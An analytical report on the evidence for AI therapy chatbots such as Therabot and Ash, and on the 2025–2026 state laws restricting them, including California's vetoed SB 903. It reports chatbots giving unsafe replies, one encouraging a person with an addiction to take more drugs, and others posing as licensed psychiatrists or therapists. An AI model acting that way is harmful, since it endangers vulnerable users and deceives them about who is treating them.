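Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages cover only the Therabot group, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. By week eight, depression scores on the waiting list had fallen more than half as much as those in the Therabot group. Therabot's benefit was real, but the 51% figure overstates it. The difference between the groups was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight.

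Jacobson compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but no one in the trial was assigned to a human therapist. Participants also knew whether they had the app, and about 27% were receiving other treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* adds that the eating-disorder group was at high risk but had no established disorder, so the result is more relevant to prevention than to treatment.

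Staff read Therabot's replies only after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Active users sent an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. At that rate, an app with 100,000 equally active users would need about 13,000 corrections over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

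The trial is therefore weak evidence for a commercial app that was trained differently and whose conversations nobody reads. Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of human work and was still in testing in September 2025.

The evidence on Ash is weaker. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who used it, with no control group. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* pointed out that 47% of the participants did not complete every assessment and that half of the sample improved little or not at all. More than a third were taking psychiatric medication. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel bad, and the people on Therabot's waiting list show how much they can improve without one, so a study with no control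 group cannot support the title's claim that the AI reduces depression.

A larger trial, with students, compared an AI program with a waiting list and with 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy led by psychologists. The program showed promising effects on anxiety and depression, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. A comparison with human therapists is more useful to legislators than another comparison with a waiting list, because Illinois requires a human to provide therapy.

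Even excellent trial results would not make a therapy chatbot legal in Illinois, because the act has no exception for tested products. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois licensing department, argued that therapy "requires empathy, it requires clinical judgment, it requires ethical responsibility", and that AI cannot truly replicate any of them "right now". If therapy needs these qualities by definition, no trial that measures symptoms could change his answer. His "right now" suggests he might reconsider, and the Associated Press reported that regulators and supporters were open to changing the laws. But developers can't design a trial to change the law, because nobody has said what result would be enough.

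Treto could also say that testing products is the FDA's job. The company behind Woebot, the older scripted chatbot, shut it down in mid-2025. Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements. Charlotte Blease, who studies trial design at Uppsala University, told KFF Health News that the FDA was giving "no rigorous advice" on how to test chatbots. A spokesperson for the federal health department replied that AI products under the agency's rules must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before they go on sale.

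### Scarce therapists

Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. At 40 one-hour sessions a week, a provider would need 40 weeks to see each of them once. Therapy without insurance can also cost hundreds of dollars an hour, while one of the more expensive apps that KFF Health News found cost $690 a year. In a poll by KFF, the health research organisation, uninsured adults reported using AI tools at about twice the rate of insured adults.

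Parikh told Tech Brew that he wanted Ash to widen access and leave human therapists free for other patients. Hillman rejected this. "Not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist", he said, but offering a bot to people with serious problems or suicidal thoughts because of a workforce shortage was "such a privileged position".

He's right that a shortage doesn't make a chatbot safe for someone who is suicidal. But his first remark somewhat supports Slingshot's claim that Ash is for people with everyday troubles, not for a crisis. The letter writer in Illinois had already seen a therapist, and hiring more therapists would not have made one available at two in the morning.

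Wright told the Associated Press that chatbots could help people "before they get to crisis" if they were rooted in science, created with experts and monitored by humans, but she said no such product was on the market.

### Vague wording and new labels

Stephan called the Illinois act "very muddy". In their paper, she and Bay complain that founders cannot tell where self-care ends and therapy begins, and get conflicting advice from their lawyers. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly objects that the act covers services that "improve" mental health, which ChatGPT may do for some users even if no one markets it as therapy.

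Supporters can point to easy cases such as the meditation app Calm, which Axios reported the act does not ban. Products between Calm and an "AI therapist" are harder cases. Slingshot and Earkick sell fairly similar products, but one left the state under the act and the other stayed, which is decent evidence that the difficulty is real.

Clearer wording would not stop companies from relabelling their products. In *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*, Baker Botts advised developers not to market their products as "therapy" unless a licensed professional would supervise them. The advice is sensible, but a company can follow the marketing part without changing its software. In March 2026 KFF Health News still found about 45 "AI therapy" apps in Apple's App Store, many with small print saying they could not diagnose or treat anything. One was OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat,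 whose privacy policy says it does not provide treatment.

"Therapy is not a legally protected term," Wright said of the country in general, though Illinois and Nevada now restrict how companies may use it. Jovan Jackson, who co-sponsored Nevada's law, defended the restriction: "It's a profession. People go to school." John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, gave another reason for it, which is that people who wrongly believe they have received treatment may put off getting it. If he's right, relabeling the same software as a "chatbot for self care" does some good because users are less likely to think they have seen a therapist, though it doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving them dangerous advice.

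### Protecting jobs

The AEI article also objects to the state's announcement, which listed protecting providers' jobs among the act's purposes. The article says the act is part of a pattern of AI laws that mix real safety concerns with "economic protectionism".

The act's supporters cite safety and accountability in reply. Its sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, said therapists had told him about a chatbot that encouraged a person with an addiction to take more drugs. In the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*, he objected to replacing the behavioral health system with "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, was "delighted" with the law. In MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*, she said a human therapist can "question and challenge"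 as well as validate.

These arguments support keeping a therapist in charge. They don't justify barring a therapist from giving her clients a chatbot and reading the transcripts, which is close to what the Therabot team did. That ban restricts licence holders as well as their competitors, so it isn't simple protectionism. But it stops a clinic from using supervised software to treat more people with fewer staff, and on this point the AEI's suspicion seems reasonable.

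### The APA's health advisory

The APA published its health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025, three months after the Illinois act. Fifteen outside experts advised on it, including Patricia Arean, a co-author of the Ash study.

In assessing the evidence, the American Psychological Association distinguishes between products more carefully than the bans do. It reports that some apps built for mental health have been linked to lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, but it considers the research on general-purpose chatbots too weak to support strong conclusions. It sees no scientific consensus that either kind has the abilities of a trained professional, and it notes a lack of large, high-quality trials. Once there is evidence that chatbots work and do no harm, it wants trials to compare them with established treatments.

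The APA asks companies to:

- tell users clearly and repeatedly that they are talking to AI
- get independent audits of safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release, and have people check samples of conversations afterwards
- build in tested procedures for crises, with links to human help
- discourage dependence by prompting breaks, limiting the chatbot's memory and making it seem less human

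Slingshot already claims to do some of this. Its slides for the FDA show Ash telling a tired user at 3 a.m. to get some rest. But its app-store listing advertises that Ash "remembers what you say", which the APA regards as a risk. Slingshot's own staff also led a safety study, so that study is not an independent audit.

The APA wants policymakers, "particularly at the federal level", to ban chatbots that pose as licensed professionals and to set evidence-based standards for every type of product that people use for mental health, whatever the maker says it is for. The standards would cover ChatGPT, and makers would gain much less from relabelling their products. The APA also asks for a new approach to the gaps in FDA oversight, a ban on selling the personal data that chatbots collect, and independent testing of systems that children can use.

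The APA agrees with Illinois that software should not replace a therapist, and its first recommendation is that people should not rely on chatbots for psychotherapy. But it does not ask for a ban on AI therapy like the one in Illinois, and it accepts chatbots as a supplement to treatment. For example, a patient with social anxiety could practise introductions with one if she later practises with people. An Illinois therapist who assigned a chatbot for that exercise would risk breaking the law. Utah's rules on disclosure and data are closer to the APA's position, although Utah requires no independent audit.

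The APA's approach also has a gap, because a chatbot that supplements "an ongoing therapeutic relationship" can't help someone who has been unable to find a therapist. The APA leaves it to researchers to find out whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists.

### Enforcement and use

It is unclear how often Utah, Nevada and Illinois have used their new powers. Pennsylvania took action in 2026 over a chatbot that had allegedly presented itself as a psychiatrist, according to Alston & Bird's *When AI Crosses the Line* (2026). The law firm treated the case as a warning about licensing, so a state may not need a special AI law to pursue the most blatant claims. The Consumer Federation of America had complained to all 50 states about therapist characters. It praised the Illinois act and asked other states to copy it, but kept pressing regulators to enforce existing laws.

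The laws' effect on use is harder to establish. In KFF's poll, about three in ten adults under 30 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in the past year, and nearly 60% of the adults who had done so did not follow up with a professional. These figures are national, so researchers can't use them to separate the effect of a state law from the rapid growth of AI. A useful study would compare Illinois or Nevada with similar states before and after the bans, and count conversations with ChatGPT as well as downloads of therapy apps. A count of downloads alone would show a drop in use even if all of Ash's roughly 1,500 users in Illinois had switched to ChatGPT.

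## More state laws and a California veto in 2026

Between April and June 2026, Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island enacted laws on AI therapy. California's legislature passed a bill almost unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Illinois and Nevada had each banned selling and advertising AI therapy and limited how clinicians use AI. The later states copied only some of these rules. The dates below come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

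| State | Enacted | In force | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee (SB 1580) | April 1 | July 1, 2026 | Claims that an AI system is a mental health professional |
| Maine | April 13 | July 29, 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado (HB26-1195) | June 3 | August 12, 2026 | Claims about AI systems, and clinicians' use of AI |
| Vermont | June 17 | June 17, 2026 | AI mental health services, advertising for them, and clinicians' use of AI |
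| Rhode Island (S 2197) | June 22 | January 1, 2027 | AI therapy, advertising for it, and clinicians' use of AI |

### Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont

These three states ban the service itself. Rhode Island's law is the closest to the Illinois act. Nobody may provide or advertise therapy there unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the professional may not leave therapeutic decisions or treatment plans to AI.

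Rhode Island also passed a chatbot safety law. It requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to report to the attorney general each year how often this happens, according to Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). The APA's Vaile Wright had suggested something similar in 2025. The law applies to chatbot operators in general, so it may well cover ChatGPT, which the therapy ban probably does not.

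Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, so a company that offers it violates consumer-protection law. In Illinois, the department that licenses therapists enforces the state's AI therapy law.

Vermont makes an exception for companies that provide AI mental health services as part of a study approved by an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. This partly addresses Nicholas Jacobson's complaint about Illinois, because it lets developers run trials. But the exception covers only the study, so even a company with excellent results would need a professional to provide the service afterwards.

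Clinicians in Vermont may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy rules if they first review and approve any mental health services. A therapist could probably use AI to draft an exercise for a client, but not let a chatbot talk to the client on its own, because she can't approve replies that haven't been written yet.

### Colorado and Tennessee

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) limits the use of AI only by therapists and other people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy. Its rules for everyone else concern claims in an AI system's advertising, interface or output. No clause forbids a company to offer a chatbot that does a therapist's work without claiming to, although the state's older licensing law might. The law is therefore narrower than two descriptions of it. Becker's wrote that it "prohibits AI therapy chatbots", and its sponsor, Representative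 Gretchen Rydin, said it requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy.

The act bans three kinds of claim:

- that the system's output comes from a licensed therapist, has a therapist's endorsement or is equivalent to a therapist's services
- that the system provides psychotherapy
- that a user's data has protection comparable to the confidentiality between therapist and client

The ban on confidentiality claims is useful because a company can't create a psychologist's legal privilege by promising it.

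A Colorado therapist may let AI take part in therapeutic communication only if the therapist, the client and the system all interact in real time. Under the act, reviewing a conversation afterwards does not count, so a clinic could not copy the Therabot trial's supervision outside a research study. Colorado, like Vermont, exempts studies that a review board oversees.

An exemption for wellness tools covers journaling, goal setting, mood monitoring, "therapeutic homework" and much else, provided the tool does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. A psychologist could probably give a client a chatbot for practising introductions, which would be risky in Illinois. But if the client has social anxiety disorder, the exercise is arguably part of treating it.

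A second exemption covers products that the FDA has cleared, or has chosen not to regulate, for delivering behavioral health interventions. The same two conditions apply. This is strange because companies often seek clearance so that they can sell a product as a treatment, and a product that treats a disorder falls outside the exemption. The exemption therefore seems to exclude most of the tested products it was meant to cover.

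Colorado's law is less strict than Illinois's about AI transcription. A client must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session, but doesn't have to consent again unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. The therapist can't turn away a client who refuses. The act doesn't ban software that detects emotions.

Tennessee's law restricts only claims, barring anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. The wording seems to cover a chatbot's claim to hold a licence during a conversation, as well as claims in advertisements. According to Digital Health Insights, Tennessee has also excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person, but that doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot, because the ban applies to whoever develops or deploys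 it.

In the earlier example, the maker of an app for low mood renames it from "AI therapist" to "self-care chatbot". The first name will be unlawful in all five states once Rhode Island's law takes effect. The new name should solve the problem in Tennessee, and probably does in Colorado too if the company adds the disclosure and avoids any claim to treat depression. In Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, as in Illinois, the company would still have to argue that its software does not provide therapy.

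### How many states ban AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois, Nevada and the five new states. Becker's had listed the same seven earlier in the year, and credited the count of new laws to a report by the Transparency Coalition, which tracks AI legislation.

Seven is a fair count of the states that restrict AI therapy by law, but only five of them ban it: Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island. Tennessee and Colorado don't prohibit companies from providing the service. Nevada's ban covers only systems "specifically programmed" to do a professional's work, so a strict count might exclude it. Rhode Island's ban was not in force in early December 2026.

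A list of states that stop chatbots from posing as therapists would be longer because it would include California, whose AB 489 took effect in January 2026. Utah belongs on neither list because it regulates mental-health chatbots but lets companies sell them.

Two more bills would complicate the count. Florida's HB 281, proposed for 2026, would restrict only clinicians, requiring them to get a client's written consent at least 24 hours before using AI to record a session. Pennsylvania's HB 1993 would restrict clinicians and also ban programming AI to provide therapy. Both summaries come from *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences prepared while considering California's own bill.

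### SB 903 and its sponsors

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. The bill took its title, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, and much of its wording from the Illinois act. California already banned AI systems from implying that they held a health care licence. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) explained that, despite this ban, concerns remained about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

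Social workers had led the campaigns in Nevada and Illinois. California's SB 903 had four sponsors: the California Psychological Association, the state's association of family therapists, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, and the California Behavioral Health Association, whose member agencies employ mental health staff. Some accounts omit the union. Scott Parker, the psychological association's chief executive, said that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy requires.

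In spring, the Board of Behavioral Sciences listed 25 supporters of the bill, most of them local providers of mental health and social services. The list did not include the APA or the social workers' California chapter.

*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the announcement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, cited an "APA" survey, but it came from the American Psychiatric Association. In that survey, 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI. This is a reason to train therapists but weak support for restricting chatbots. The announcement also named Therabot, Dartmouth's research app, among the "AI Therapists" that companies had begun to advertise.

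### What the licensing boards wanted

California's Board of Psychology began supporting the bill on February 13. Padilla amended it heavily in April, and Whitney (2026) explained the changes to the board's legislative committee in *SB 903 (Padilla) Mental health professionals*. The amendments moved enforcement from the Department of Consumer Affairs to the individual licensing boards. A new definition of "licensed professional" included psychiatrists, which avoided the confusion Illinois had created by excluding physicians. An employer that chose the AI tool would be responsible for deploying it lawfully.

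The April version still banned anyone from providing or advertising psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. It also barred AI from detecting emotions or judging how urgently someone needed care. An AI system could talk with clients only if it complied with federal health privacy rules and was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The earlier wording had apparently required FDA approval, so the April version was considerably looser.

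Whitney thought the amendments had "clarified any remaining ambiguity" about enforcement. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists, clinical social workers and counselors, disagreed. It argued that if a chatbot provided therapy without claiming a particular profession, the case could belong to itself, the Board of Psychology, the Medical Board or the Board of Registered Nursing. The board seems right, and this uncertainty is a serious weakness in a law aimed at software. A human therapist usually practises under one licence, but a chatbot has none, so nothing assigns it to a board.

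The board's staff had other complaints:

- The bill permitted clinicians to use AI for administrative tasks only by implication, through its definitions.
- It was unclear whether they needed a client's consent for anything besides recording, transcription and screening.
- The definition of a licensed professional omitted educational psychologists.

A board committee also wanted consent in writing, where the April text accepted a verbal agreement.

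The board expected about 150 more complaints a year, a 5% increase, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate how much work cases against employers or chatbot companies would bring. Over the past year it had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy. It gave three examples, all involving licensed therapists: one used AI for notes after the client had refused, one accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and one used AI to guide a session. These complaints suggest that the boards would have spent much of their time on their own licence holders. The small number doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because people harmed by one may not think of complaining to a licensing board.

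The California Board of Behavioral Sciences still held a "support if amended" position in August. The Medical Board of California's *Mental Health Professionals* (2026) gave that board's position as neutral.

### Opponents and the narrower bill

By spring, six organisations had registered opposition: the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology group TechNet, the telehealth company Teladoc Health and ATA Action, which lobbies for the telehealth industry. The professions were divided over the bill, which psychologists and family therapists sponsored and the state's main physicians' association opposed.

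The April text suggests some reasons. The bill would have stopped hospitals and telehealth companies, which have many patients to sort, from using AI to assess how urgently a person needed psychotherapy. It would also have made employers responsible for the tools they required. According to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, it would have prohibited companies from storing data obtained from psychotherapy. Read literally, that could have ruled out the note-taking software that another part of the bill allowed.

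The Senate passed the April version 39–0 on May 19, and the Assembly then amended it three times, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). By the summer, the ban on companies had narrowed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as a ban on advertising or "otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Ibarra (2026) likewise reported in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that the bill would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and add rules for AI in formal health settings. Padilla still described the bill as a ban on AI therapy. It had started out close to the Illinois act but was now much more like Colorado's, regulating companies' claims and clinicians' practice.

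The Assembly passed it 74–1 on August 30. Padilla's office reported the vote as 71–4, perhaps because members changed or added votes afterwards. The Senate agreed to the amendments 40–0 the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30. LegiScan records the veto but not his reasons. Both houses had passed the bill with far more than the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, but the legislative session had ended on August 31.

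### What California has instead

Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). As the Board of Behavioral Sciences summarised it in spring, the bill bars health facilities and medical offices from using AI to replace a licensed provider's professional judgment or to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. A hospital therefore could not leave its diagnoses to a chatbot. But a company that sells an app directly to the public is neither a health facility nor a medical office, so AB 1979 would probably not affect a product like Ash.

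For those products, California relies mainly on AB 489 and its older licensing laws. Under AB 489, each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, a point the Utah, Nevada and Illinois laws left open. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine people up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice, and licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction. Nobody seems to have established whether a chatbot "practises" under the licensing laws.

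Children have more protection under SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue the company. In its 2025 advisory, the APA had asked for independent testing of AI systems that children can use, and SB 1119 comes closer to that request than SB 903 did. The law applies to any companion chatbot that interacts with minors, whatever the company calls it.

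### Federal action

In late September, while Newsom was deciding on these bills, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington. WilmerHale reported that the executives endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Companies that sell one app nationwide have a reason to prefer a single federal standard, since they now have to check each state's definition of therapy.

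A president's preference for self-regulation does not override the state therapy laws. That would take an act of Congress that displaces them or a valid federal agency rule that conflicts with them, and neither appears to exist.

Colorado's exemption depends partly on which products the FDA clears or chooses not to regulate, so the agency could widen it without any change to the Colorado act. Only Colorado's legislature could remove the exemption's condition that a product must not treat a mental health disorder.
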